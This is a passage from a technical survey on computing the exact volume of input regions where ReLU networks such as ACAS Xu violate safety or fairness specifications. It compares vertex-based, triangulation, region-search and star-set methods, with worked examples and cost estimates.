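The trapezium, where both units are on, needs one cut. Two of its sides don't contain the corner (3/4, 1/4): the side from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the side from (1, 1) to (3/4, 3/4). Joining each side to that corner gives triangles with areas 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 3/16.

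Removing redundant inequalities matters more as the problem grows. The simplest way to find vertices is to compute where every group of d boundaries meets, then discard the points that break another inequality. For the triangle, this means checking 21 pairs of boundaries with the redundant inequalities included and three pairs without them.

The stars of a real network have many more inequalities. Network 4,2 has 484,555 regions in the box for property 2. A splitting tree with that many leaves has an average depth of at least log₂ 484,555, or about 19, so the average star has at least about 19 inequalities from splits. The box adds 10 and the specification adds 4, for a total of at least about 33. There are 237,336 ways to choose five boundaries out of 33, compared with 252 ways to choose five out of 10. Practical programs use more efficient searches than trying every combination, and many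 accept redundant inequalities, so removing them first is optional in low dimensions.

### When the enumeration already knows the corners

Some exact tools avoid most of this work by keeping the vertices of every set throughout the enumeration. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) does this with the face lattice, a record of a polytope's faces and how they fit together. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, reduced the record to a table of facets and vertices. A follow-up by the same group, *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), explains that the table has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex and a 0 elsewhere. The table for the violating triangle is:

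| Facet | (1/2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3/4, 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| α₁ = α₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α₁ + α₂ = 3/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An affine layer moves the vertices but leaves the table unchanged. An affine function on a polytope reaches its extremes at vertices, so the program finds the lowest and highest values of a unit's z by computing z at each vertex, without solving an LP. If z has the same sign at every vertex, the unit doesn't cut the region. Hanin and Rolnick used this test to count regions on two-dimensional slices.

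If the signs differ, the program splits the polytope by placing a new vertex where z is zero on each edge whose ends have opposite signs. It uses the table to identify the edges. Two vertices form an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they share.

This gives the violating triangle with hardly any calculation. The region where only h₁ is on has corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), where the output y is 0, 1 and 0. The condition y ≥ 1/2 keeps (1, 1) and cuts the two edges leading to it at their midpoints, (1/2, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). These are the three vertices found above, obtained without solving any LPs. The only remaining steps are cutting into simplices and computing determinants. The standard method requires the facets that don't contain a given vertex, which are marked by the zeros in that vertex's column.

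Yang and colleagues used the vertices to repair networks instead. They mapped each set of bad outputs back to the inputs that produce it and used the vertices of the violating polytopes as extra training examples. They also used the shortcut of dropping provably safe sets early, which made their analysis about five times faster than exact analysis alone and halved its memory use.

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) also starts from vertices and reports that its exact algorithm outperforms earlier reachability methods on ACAS Xu.

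Storing vertices moves work from the volume step to the enumeration step, where the program does it for every region, including the safe ones. Before the first split, an input box in d dimensions already has 2ᵈ corners, which is 32 for five inputs and more than a million for 20. A star needs only 2d inequalities to represent the same box.

### How the cost of one polytope grows

A cube is a reasonable stand-in for a typical region. A cube in d dimensions has 2d facets, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that regions have about that many on average, or fewer, if the network has one hidden layer, its boundaries are in general position and the input box is large. With five inputs and more than 55 units, the bound on the average is 11 facets. For deeper networks, the paper's proofs cover only special cases, such as two inputs,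 where regions have at most four sides on average.

In experiments on a network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, trained on medical records, no sampled region had more than 22 facets. In a modified version of LeNet-5, an image network with 784 inputs, each region is defined by 26,796 inequalities. Random probing found that an average of 1,677 of these were facets, close to the 1,568 facets of a 784-dimensional cube.

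A region with few facets can still need many simplices. A four-dimensional cube has 8 facets but can't be cut into fewer than 16 simplices, which contradicts Fan and colleagues, who also bound the number of simplices by the number of facets. The standard method produces even more simplices than this minimum. Each vertex of a d-dimensional cube has d facets opposite it, and each of those is a (d − 1)-dimensional cube, so the method produces d × (d − 1) × … × 1 = d! simplices.

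A d × d determinant takes about (2/3)d³ arithmetic operations. The times in the table assume a billion operations per second and exclude the search for vertices.

| Inputs | Facets | Vertices | Simplices | Time with simplices | Time with one term per vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 120 | 10 microseconds | 3 microseconds |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 5,040 | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
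| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 2.4 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
| 15 | 30 | 32,768 | 1.3 trillion | 34 days | 74 milliseconds |

Better triangulations exist, but *Convergence analysis for Lasserre's measure--based hierarchy of upper bounds for polynomial optimization* (2014) notes that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even in three dimensions and that the number of simplices can still be exponentially large.

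The last column belongs to a formula by the mathematician Jim Lawrence, which avoids triangulation. It applies to simple polytopes, where exactly d facets meet at each vertex, as they do in a cube. Choose a direction c that isn't perpendicular to any edge. Then

vol = Σᵥ (c·v)ᵈ / (d! × |det Aᵥ| × γ₁γ₂…γ_d),

where the sum runs over the vertices v. The rows of Aᵥ are the left-hand sides of the d inequalities that hold with equality at v, all written in the form aα ≤ q, and γ₁, …, γ_d are the weights that combine those rows into c.

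For the violating triangle with c = (1, 0), the vertices (1, 1), (1/2, 1) and (3/4, 3/4) contribute 1/2, 1/8 and −9/16, which add up to an area of 1/16. The terms are bigger than the area and mostly cancel, so a program that rounds its numbers loses precision.

This formula should normally work for violating polytopes. In d dimensions, d boundaries are enough to fix a vertex. With trained weights, another boundary is unlikely to pass exactly through that vertex unless something in the network forces it to, such as a layer with very few active units.

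The choice of method matters a good deal in high dimensions, but less in low ones. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, call every earlier method "hopelessly impractical" either for simple polytopes or for simplicial ones, whose facets are all simplices, and propose a new method to fix this. *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) compared triangulation with a method that, like Lawrence's, uses cones at the vertices. Triangulation was faster on simplicial polytopes and the cone method was faster on simple ones, but their running times were close in low dimensions.

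The methods also need different inputs. Lasserre and Zeron, in *A new algorithm for the volume of a convex polytope*, point out that Lawrence's formula needs both the inequalities and the vertices, while Lasserre's earlier algorithm needs only the inequalities, which a star provides. According to *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018), the widely used package Vinci can't find vertices itself, so a program that uses Vinci's vertex-based methods needs a second package to find them.

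Computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, but for a fixed number of dimensions d it takes time polynomial in the length N of the polytope's description, at most N to a power proportional to d. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) relies on this polynomial bound to compute a volume in much the same way as a violation volume, by cutting the unit cube into polytopes with hyperplanes and adding up the volumes of those that belong to the set. Daroczy (2020), in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, argues that exact region volumes are infeasible because of the #P-hardness result. This objection is right for image networks but doesn't apply to ACAS Xu.

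### How many regions there are to find

The cost of enumeration depends mainly on the number of regions. The theorem of Hanin and Rolnick bounds this number on average. For a network with N hidden units and n inputs, where N is at least n, and a cube in the input space,

average number of regions in the cube / volume of the cube ≤ (TN)ⁿ / n!.

The average is over random weights and biases, and the theorem makes several assumptions. The weights must have a continuous distribution, and so must any group of biases once the other parameters are fixed. The density of k biases can't exceed Bᵏ for some constant B, so the biases can't cluster too tightly. For the gradient of each unit, the average of the mth power of its length can't exceed Gᵐ at any input, for some constant G. The network must have one output and no shared weights (which rules out convolutional networks), and the sides of the cube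 must be longer than some minimum.

The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant T, which depends on B and G, so the bound can't predict how many regions a particular network has. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees B and G stay small during training. They tested this by training networks with 96 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training never raised the number by more than a small factor.

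The simpler estimate Nⁿ/n! comes from networks with a single hidden layer, where N boundaries in general position produce exactly

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, C(N, i) being the number of ways to choose i of them. For 300 units and 5 inputs this is 19.9 billion, and Nⁿ/n! is 20.3 billion. For deeper networks it is only a heuristic.

To compare it with the ACAS Xu counts, we can crudely assume that all 20 billion regions lie within the networks' input range and are evenly spread.

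| Input box | Share of the full range | Regions expected | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 4,2 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 million | 484,555 |
| Property 3, network 2,8 | 1 in 40 million | 500 | 421 |
| Property 4, 13 networks | 0 | 0 | 542 to 13,143 |
| Property 7 | all | 20 billion | hundreds of millions, search unfinished |

The close match for property 3 is probably luck. The assumption fails for property 4, whose box is flat in one direction and so has no five-dimensional volume, but still cuts through thousands of regions. A thin box meets more regions than its volume suggests. The estimate is still within a factor of ten for both boxes that have nonzero volume and a complete count.

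### Which step takes longer

Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, give a formula for the total work of enumeration. It is proportional to

number of layers × width of the widest layer × time for one LP × number of regions.

For an ACAS Xu network, the first two factors allow up to 300 LPs per region. Quickly computed bounds settle most units without an LP, and Bak and colleagues' tool needed only about 1.4 milliseconds per region on network 4,2.

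The time for the volume step is the number of violating polytopes times the time to measure one. With five inputs, the determinants for a cube take about 10 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time for finding a region. The clean-up, which removes redundant inequalities, could take longer than the determinants. It takes about 33 LPs for an average star on network 4,2, and finding the star may well have taken fewer, since there is only about one split per region and a split needs at most two LPs. But the program has to measure only the regions with violations, while it has to visit all of them. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues with a made-up specification, 60 out of 421 regions had violations.

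If a network has few inputs and many units, finding the regions should take longer than measuring them. Adding units widens the gap, because there are more regions to find and more units to test in each, while the average region still has about 2d facets.

Adding inputs has the opposite effect. Going from d − 1 to d inputs multiplies the number of simplices in a cube by d but makes an LP only a little slower. At 1.4 milliseconds per region, computing the determinants alone takes as long as the enumeration once there are about seven inputs if every region contains a violation, or about eight if one in seven does. With Lawrence's formula, the corresponding figures are about eleven and thirteen inputs. These estimates are rough because they treat every violating polytope as a cube and ignore the time spent finding vertices.

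Few published measurements exist to check them against. Tran and colleagues compared the time to compute stars with the time for safety checks, not with the time to compute volumes. Drammis and colleagues timed only enumeration. Büeler, Enge and Fukuda (2000), in *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes*, timed a range of volume algorithms. Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, reran the old software on a modern machine and got shorter times. Both papers used general test polytopes, not regions of a neural network.

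The experiments of Drammis and colleagues show how much finding regions and measuring them can differ in difficulty when a network has many inputs. They trained networks on images of handwritten characters with 196, 441 or 784 pixels, using two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 units each. When a network has more inputs than units, nearly every pattern in the first layer can occur, so the number of regions depends mostly on the number of units. Adding two units per layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten, while larger images made less difference. With 99 processes running in parallel, they listed more than 100 million regions for their largest networks.

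Computing the volume of even one of those regions from its vertices would be infeasible. The box of possible 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, before the network divides it into regions.

Exact volume software stops working long before that. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* quotes a claim that several packages can't handle general polytopes in more than 15 dimensions. It disputes the figure based on experience with its own program, Normaliz, but a somewhat higher limit wouldn't help with images. In higher dimensions, each volume can instead be estimated by random sampling, as *Efficient Random-Walk Methods for Approximating Polytope Volume* (Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2013) did in about 100 dimensions.

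## Collecting activation patterns one at a time: SpaceScanner and region-to-region search

The star-set method starts with the whole input box and cuts it into pieces. A program can instead build the list of regions one input at a time. It runs the network on an input, records which hidden units are on, and writes down the inequalities of the region that contains the input. Then it looks for an input with a different pattern. The program can measure each new region immediately, so it has sound bounds on the violation rate long before the list is complete.

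The hard part is finding inputs with new activation patterns. SpaceScanner, a tool from 2020, tries many inputs and rejects those whose patterns it has already found. Reachable polyhedral marching steps from each region into its neighbours until there are no new regions left.

### From one input to a region

In the worked example on the unit square, the input (0.9, 0.5) gives z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 for the first unit and z = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the second, so both units are on. Its region is the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂, and the output there is 2x₁ − 1. Adding the condition y > 1/2 gives the violating trapezium. None of this needs an LP, because the region contains the input and so can't be empty.

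Working out the inequalities takes little computation for larger networks too. Running an ACAS Xu network on one input takes about 13,000 multiplications, and working out all 300 inequalities with the recursion of Chaudhari and Moura takes about six times as many.

Software testers call the technique concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". They run a program on an actual input and record each condition that decided which branch it took. A ReLU unit is a branch, so the recorded conditions are the inequalities that define the input's region.

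Ordinary concolic testing then reverses one of the recorded conditions and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the new combination. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) adapted PyCT, an existing concolic testing tool, to explore how networks treat people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. They aim to test and verify fairness, which a single violating pair of inputs can refute. Measuring a violation rate also requires the volume of every region.

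### Bounds from an incomplete list

Suppose a program has found some of the regions in the input box. Each region consists of a violating polytope, which may be empty, and a safe remainder. Regions don't overlap, so the violating volumes found so far add up to a lower bound on the violation volume. The safe volumes found so far limit how large it can be. Dividing by the volume of the box gives

violating volume found / box volume ≤ violation rate ≤ 1 − safe volume found / box volume.

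The gap between the two bounds is the share of the box that the program hasn't explored. For the unit square, four well-chosen inputs close it completely:

| Input | h₁, h₂ | Violating area | Safe area | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | on, on | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 15/16 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | off, off | 0 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | on, off | 1/16 | 3/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |
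| (0.5, 0.1) | off, on | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

Someone who only needed to know whether the violation rate is below 60% could stop after the third input. An algorithm is called anytime if it gives a valid answer whenever it stops and a better one the longer it runs.

A complete enumeration needs only the volumes of the violating polytopes, but the upper bound from an incomplete list needs the volume of every region found, including those with no violations. With five inputs, this extra work hardly matters. Computing the determinants at 10 microseconds per region would take about five seconds for all 484,555 regions of network 4,2 in the property 2 box, plus the time to find the regions' corners.

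### How SpaceScanner works

Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, built SpaceScanner to compute such bounds for questions of fairness, robustness and sensitivity. Pasareanu, in *SafeDNN*, a set of slides about research at NASA, outlines the procedure:

1. Run the network on a concrete input and record the activation pattern.
2. Look for the pattern in a tree of all patterns found so far. If it is already there, reject the input.
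3. If the pattern is new, add it to the tree and combine its inequalities with conditions on the output, for example that a particular class has the best score.
4. Compute the volume of the resulting set.
5. Stop at a limit chosen by the user, such as the share of the domain covered, the number of patterns found or the percentage of inputs rejected.

Rejecting an input is fast because following its pattern down the tree takes at most one step per hidden unit. The slow work in steps 3 and 4 happens only once for each region, however many inputs fall into it.

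The percentage of rejected inputs can be used to estimate coverage. If the inputs are uniformly random, the chance that the next one has a new pattern equals the unexplored share of the box. When 99 of the last 100 inputs were repeats, about 1% of the box is probably unexplored. Adding up the measured regions gives the unexplored share directly. Pasareanu uses the covered share as the tool's measure of confidence, which differs from confidence in statistics. At 95% coverage, the result is certain for that 95% of the box, but the remaining 5% could contain anything.

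It is less clear whether SpaceScanner computes each polytope's volume exactly. For uniform inputs, Pasareanu gives the probability of an event as the volume of its constraints divided by the volume of the domain, which suggests an exact computation. Converse and colleagues describe a procedure that turns the collected constraints into "arbitrarily tight, sound interval bounds" on the probabilities. This could mean that the tool bounds each volume from below and above, or that it computes the volumes exactly and the interval comes only from the unexplored regions.

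The result is sound in both cases. If a program has only a lower bound on each volume, it can add the bounds for the violating polytopes to get the lower end of the interval, and subtract the bounds for the safe parts from the total to get the upper end. The gap is then the unexplored share plus the volume the lower bounds miss. Shrinking the gap to zero requires finding all the regions and measuring them ever more precisely.

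For inputs that aren't uniform, SpaceScanner divides the domain into cells and gives each cell a probability, as in a histogram. If cell sᵢ has probability pᵢ and inputs are uniform within each cell, the probability of an event D is

Pr(D) = Σᵢ pᵢ × vol(D ∩ sᵢ) / vol(sᵢ).

A program must cut each polytope along every cell boundary it crosses and measure each piece separately. A histogram with 10 intervals for each of five inputs has 100,000 cells, so fine histograms are practical only for a few inputs.

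### The ACAS Xu robustness study

The best-documented use of SpaceScanner is a study of ACAS Xu network 1,1, whose set-up Boetius and colleagues describe and later repeated. The study starts from 25 reference inputs, five for each of the five pieces of advice. Around each reference input, it varies the first two values, the distance and direction of the intruder, by up to 5% of their full ranges and keeps the other three fixed. It then bounds the probability that the network gives each piece of advice in each of the 25 resulting rectangles, for a total of 125 probabilities.

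Păsăreanu reports that the network was highly robust where it advised clear-of-conflict, but more vulnerable to small changes where it advised weak left, strong left or strong right. Statistical sampling gave comparable results overall but missed some cases with a nonzero probability of a wrong answer. *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues, 2020), an earlier short paper with an ACAS Xu case study, gives as a reason for using exact constraints that sampling can underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs.

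SpaceScanner took an average of 33 minutes per problem, or about 69 hours for all 125, while the branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues later averaged 21 seconds on weaker hardware. The two studies used different reference inputs, because the ACAS Xu training data isn't public and Boetius and colleagues had to choose theirs at random, but this is unlikely to explain why their method was almost 100 times faster.

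The 33 minutes are surprising because the problems are small. Only two inputs vary, so every region is a polygon whose area is trivial to compute. The crude estimate Nⁿ/n! gives 45,000 regions for a whole two-dimensional slice of a network with 300 units. Each rectangle covers at most 1% of its slice, or about 450 regions. If SpaceScanner visited all of these, it took more than four seconds per region, compared with 1.4 milliseconds for Bak and colleagues' star-set tool on network 4,2. SpaceScanner must have spent the time on something other than polygon geometry, perhaps on a general-purpose method for quantifying constraints, but it has no public code to check this against.

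A program could also list the regions in each rectangle once and use that list for five of the 125 problems, because the regions are the same for all five pieces of advice.

### What random inputs find and what they miss

The probability that a uniformly random input lands in a region is the region's share p of the box's volume. The chance of missing the region in n independent draws is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Sampling finds large regions quickly but may take millions of draws to find small ones.

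A box might have 10 large regions that each fill 9% of it and 1,000 small ones that each fill 0.01%. After 100 draws, a program will almost certainly have found all the large regions and so have explored about 90% of the box. Finding all the small ones takes about 75,000 draws on average. If only one small region contains violations, the program needs 10,000 draws on average to find it, and the lower bound stays at zero until then. After 10,000 draws, the upper bound is typically still almost 4%.

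Random draws find every region fastest when the regions are equal in size. In that case, finding all 484,555 regions of network 4,2 in the property 2 box would take about 6.6 million draws. Running the network that many times takes only a minute or two, but real regions vary in size, and the smallest ones determine how long a complete search takes.

Still, drawing inputs to find regions is much better than drawing them to find violations. Suppose one input in 10,000 violates the specification, and all the violating inputs are in one region that fills 1% of the box. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 random inputs will include no violation. But at least one of them is almost certain to land in the region, and from that input a program can compute the whole violating polytope, even if the input itself is safe. This advantage disappears if the region containing the violations is tiny. That may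 be true of network 5,3, since the star-set search went through nearly the entire property 2 box before it found a violation.

Merging regions can let a program cover more of the box with each input. The program starts from an input's full activation pattern and drops units from it, beginning with the last layer, as long as every input that fits the shortened pattern still gets the same class. If all units in the earlier layers stay fixed, the remaining conditions are still linear, so the merged set is a polytope whose volume the program can compute in a single calculation. Dingliwal and colleagues tested this on their diabetes network. For 53 of the 127 patterns they started from, the region already contained inputs of both classes, so the program could not drop any units. Merged sets built from different inputs can overlap, so the program has to remove the overlaps before adding volumes.

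Chaudhari and Moura avoided random draws by computing which patterns are most likely. They modelled each class of handwritten digits as a Gaussian and used its mean and covariance to select a set of patterns for a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. As they raised the threshold that controls the size of this set, it included more of the patterns produced by test images. This method could be used to choose which regions to measure first, but even if the set includes most test images' patterns, that does not give a sound bound on the probability outside it.

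### Crossing from each region into its neighbours

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) presented a search that doesn't depend on chance, and a longer 2022 version added a formal proof of correctness. The search has five steps.

1. Run the network on a starting input that isn't on a boundary, and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities of the region. Remove duplicates, then test each remaining inequality for redundancy with an LP.
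3. Each inequality that survives and comes from a hidden unit marks a face shared with a neighbouring region. Work out the neighbour's pattern.
4. Add this pattern to a waiting list, unless the search has already visited it or it is already on the list.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Adding the conditions for a bad output to each region's inequalities gives the violating polytopes. Vincent and Schwager point out that one run can handle several sets of outputs by repeating only this last step for each set.

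In the unit square, the search starts again from (0.9, 0.5), in a region with three sides. The side on x₁ = 1 is the edge of the square, so there is no region to search beyond it. Crossing x₁ + x₂ = 1 switches h₁ off, and crossing x₁ = x₂ switches h₂ off. This adds two new patterns to the list, and each leads to the region where both units are off. The search has then found all four regions. Random sampling would need an average of 8.3 inputs to find all four.

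The search reaches every region of positive volume if the input domain is connected, as any box is. A straight line from a point inside the starting region to a point inside any other region may pass through an edge or corner where several regions meet, but these have at least two dimensions fewer than the input space, so moving an endpoint slightly avoids them. The line then crosses only faces, and each face leads to a neighbouring region, however small. If the domain consists of two separate boxes, the search needs a starting input in each.

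For the same reason, a program can't save time by entering only regions that contain violations. The violating set may consist of several separate parts with safe regions between them.

Vincent and Schwager also value the search because it gives results early, whereas they say exact layer-by-layer methods deliver everything at the end. This is true when those methods search breadth-first, but the depth-first search that Bak and colleagues used finishes one star at a time, so it can give the same kind of bounds from an incomplete list.

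### Which units switch at a face

Flipping the unit whose boundary forms the face usually gives the neighbour's pattern, but it can give the wrong pattern when units in later layers have a boundary in the same place.

Suppose that the search crosses from a region where h₁ is on to one where it is off. A second-layer unit with z = h₁ is on in the first region, where h₁ is positive, and off in the second, where h₁ is zero, so both units have to flip. A second-layer unit with z = −h₁ has its boundary in the same place but is off on both sides, because z goes from negative to zero. Flipping every unit whose boundary lies on the face would therefore also be wrong.

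Vincent and Schwager prove a rule for updating the units' states when crossing a face. A unit keeps its state if its boundary doesn't coincide with the face. Such a unit's z is nonzero at almost every point of the face, so by continuity it has the same sign just before and just after the crossing. For each unit whose boundary does coincide with the face, the program recomputes the inequality on the far side, working from the first layer to the last, and chooses the state for which the inequality either points away from the old region or reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

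An inequality of the form 0 ≤ 0 means that z is zero throughout the new region, so the region could be counted twice. A program that adds volumes must therefore always choose the same state in this case (off, if "on" means z > 0).

### What a complete search costs

Crossing faces takes more LPs than splitting stars. An ACAS Xu region has up to 300 inequalities from hidden units, and in the worst case each needs its own LP. Vincent and Schwager first put a bounding box around the region, which identified up to 90% of the redundant inequalities but could still leave about 40 LPs per region. A face-crossing search also starts again from the first layer in every region, whereas star splitting reuses the work on the early layers. However, the face-crossing search removes each region's redundant inequalities along the way, which is useful for the volume step.

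The search also has to record which regions it has already found. With five inputs, a typical region has about ten faces, so the search can reach it about ten times. Vincent and Schwager note that only the activation patterns have to stay in memory, since the program can save finished regions elsewhere. For an ACAS Xu network, each pattern takes 300 bits, so the patterns of all 484,555 regions of network 4,2 in the property 2 box take about 18 megabytes. The estimated 20 billion regions of the full input space would take 750 gigabytes.

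An older algorithm called reverse search avoids this problem. As Drammis and colleagues explain, it gives every region exactly one parent among its neighbours and enters a region only from that parent, so it never lists a region twice, even without a record of earlier visits. They also report that, on most test cases, reverse search is slower than adding one boundary at a time and checking which regions it cuts.

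The smallest example in the longer paper is a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, which has 166 regions, compared with 200 from the estimate Nⁿ/n!. The largest, with about 100,000 regions, is a model of an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images and is controlled by a network called TaxiNet. Vincent and Schwager used it to find the starting states from which the aircraft settles into a stable position, and they report that this is two orders of magnitude more regions than other methods had handled for that purpose. They also ran the search on ACAS Xu networks, where it found unsafe inputs faster than an exact layer-by-layer method. They did not add up volumes in any of these examples.

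If only the inputs near a given point matter, a program can avoid LPs. Pasareanu describes Fast Geometric Projections, a method by Fromherz and colleagues that checks whether a network's answer can change within a fixed distance of an input. Because each unit's boundary is treated as a flat surface, the method can compute the input's distance to it with a short formula. It then crosses every boundary within the fixed distance. On networks trained to resist attacks, the method was about 1,000 times faster than GeoCert, an earlier region-to-region search, and was inconclusive in 3–5% of cases.

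The shortcut can produce patterns that no input has, because the surface may come close to the input at a point outside the region, where it isn't a face. These patterns wouldn't change a volume sum, since an empty set adds zero, but the volume step would have to recognise empty sets reliably.

### Listing regions in parallel

The largest complete counts, of more than 100 million regions, come from the image networks of Drammis and colleagues. Their algorithm makes each conceivable first-layer pattern a separate task, rather than crossing faces. A layer of 15 units gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks. For each task, a worker first solves an LP to find an input with that pattern. If there is one, the worker checks which second-layer units cut the set of inputs with that pattern.

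The input found by the LP then saves further LPs, just as the sample point does in Bak and colleagues' star-set tool.

The tasks are independent and so easy to distribute, but their running times vary widely. For a network with 441 inputs and two hidden layers of 15 units, a task took 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Tasks in which more first-layer units were on took longer, because the second layer then cuts the set into more regions. Drammis and colleagues therefore give each worker a new task when it finishes one, instead of dividing the tasks equally in advance. At 43 seconds each, the 32,768 tasks would take about 16 days on one worker, or about four hours on 99.

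Trying every first-layer pattern makes sense only because these networks have more inputs than first-layer units, so nearly every pattern occurs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 first-layer units. That gives about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns, but 50 boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions. For such networks, Drammis and colleagues sketch but do not implement two alternatives, a parallel reverse search of the first layer and a version that adds one boundary at a time.

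## Adding region volumes to measure unfair decisions

Networks also make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. One way to test their fairness is to measure how often a decision would change if only the person's race or sex were different. The inputs for which it would change form a finite union of polytopes, so a program can measure their total volume much as it does for the violating inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with star sets in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*.

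People are spread unevenly over an input box, though. A box that allows any age and any amount of work experience includes 20-year-olds with 40 years of experience. The volumes therefore need weights that reflect how common each kind of person is, and someone has to supply them.

### Turning two groups into violating polytopes

The method requires the protected feature, such as race, to be an input to the network. The program fixes this input at the value for group A, enumerates the regions over the remaining inputs, and keeps the polytopes on which the network makes the decision of interest, such as approving a loan. Together, these polytopes form group A's acceptance region, ρ(A). A second run with the value for group B gives ρ(B).

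An input violates fairness if it lies in one acceptance region but not the other. The inputs accepted only for group A may not form a convex set, so the program finds their volume by subtraction. It intersects every polytope in ρ(A) with every polytope in ρ(B), adds the volumes of these overlaps, and subtracts the total from the volume of ρ(A). For each pair, it solves an LP to check whether the two polytopes overlap.

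For a network with 24 hidden units and three inputs, the estimate Nⁿ/n! gives about 2,300 regions. If half of them are accepted for each group, there are about 1.3 million pairs to check. Star splitting creates no empty sets, so a program could avoid most of these LPs by passing each polytope of ρ(A) through the network again with the protected feature set to B.

The two people share every other feature, so a single point describes both and the comparison adds no dimensions. Some definitions of fairness instead compare people who are merely similar. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) handles these with two copies of the network and two separate sets of inputs. This doubles the number of dimensions, so exact volumes take much more computation.

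### Three measures of unfairness

Let P_A and P_B be the probability densities of the two groups over the other features. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues define three measures.

The volumetric symmetric difference (VSD) ignores the densities and adds up plain volumes:

VSD = vol(accepted only as A) + vol(accepted only as B).

The weighted symmetric difference (WSD) uses each group's own density:

WSD = P_A(accepted only as A) + P_B(accepted only as B).

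Net preference (NP) applies one group's acceptance region to both groups and takes the difference between their acceptance rates. It does the same with the other group's region and keeps the larger difference. VSD and WSD detect rules that depend on the group itself, while NP detects rules that are the same for everyone but favour the features of one group. A network with no race input scores zero on VSD and WSD, but its NP can still be high if it relies on a proxy for race, such as a postcode.

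The paper's printed formulas don't quite match these descriptions. The formula for WSD uses the wrong group's density in both halves, but the two errors cancel in the sum. The formula for NP compares each group's acceptance rate under its own region, which is a different quantity from the one described.

### How density changes the unit-square result

We add one more input to the worked example, g, which is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Suppose the network rejects a person when y − g > 1/2. Since y is never above 1, the network accepts everyone in group A. It rejects people in group B exactly when y > 1/2. The inputs that satisfy this condition are the violating set from before, so VSD is 5/16.

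Now suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B are in the right half of the square, spread evenly within each half. The right half has an area of 1/2, so the density there is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. All three violating polytopes lie in the right half, so we only need to multiply their areas by these densities.

| Violating polytope | Area | Share of group A | Share of group B |
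|---|---|---|---|
| Upper triangle | 1/16 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Lower triangle | 1/16 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Trapezium | 3/16 | 30% | 7.5% |
| Total | 5/16 | 50% | 12.5% |

WSD is 50% because half of group A is accepted only for being in group A. It leaves out the 12.5% of group B that is rejected for being in group B, because it measures only how many people are helped by their group. The two percentages are equal when the groups have the same density, and WSD is then the share of people whose decision would switch if their group changed. An auditor concerned mainly about the people a network harms should also report the percentage rejected because of their group.

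### Discrete features and the density grid

Many facts about people are categories, such as type of job. Networks usually receive these in one-hot form, with one input per option that is 1 if the option applies and 0 otherwise. Volume makes no sense along such inputs because nobody is halfway between two options. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues run the continuous computation once for every combination of categories. For a weighted measure, the result is

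Σₖ P(combination k in the group) × P(violation, given combination k),

where the second factor is an integral over the continuous inputs only. The number of runs grows quickly. Eleven features with ten options each have 100 billion combinations.

Integrating the density directly over a polytope was too slow with more than two continuous inputs. The researchers therefore used an evenly spaced grid with one density value per cell, much like SpaceScanner's histograms. The result is exact if the density is constant within each cell but approximate if it is smooth, so the computed WSD and NP are not strictly proven values. Using the lowest and highest density in each cell would give sound bounds on both.

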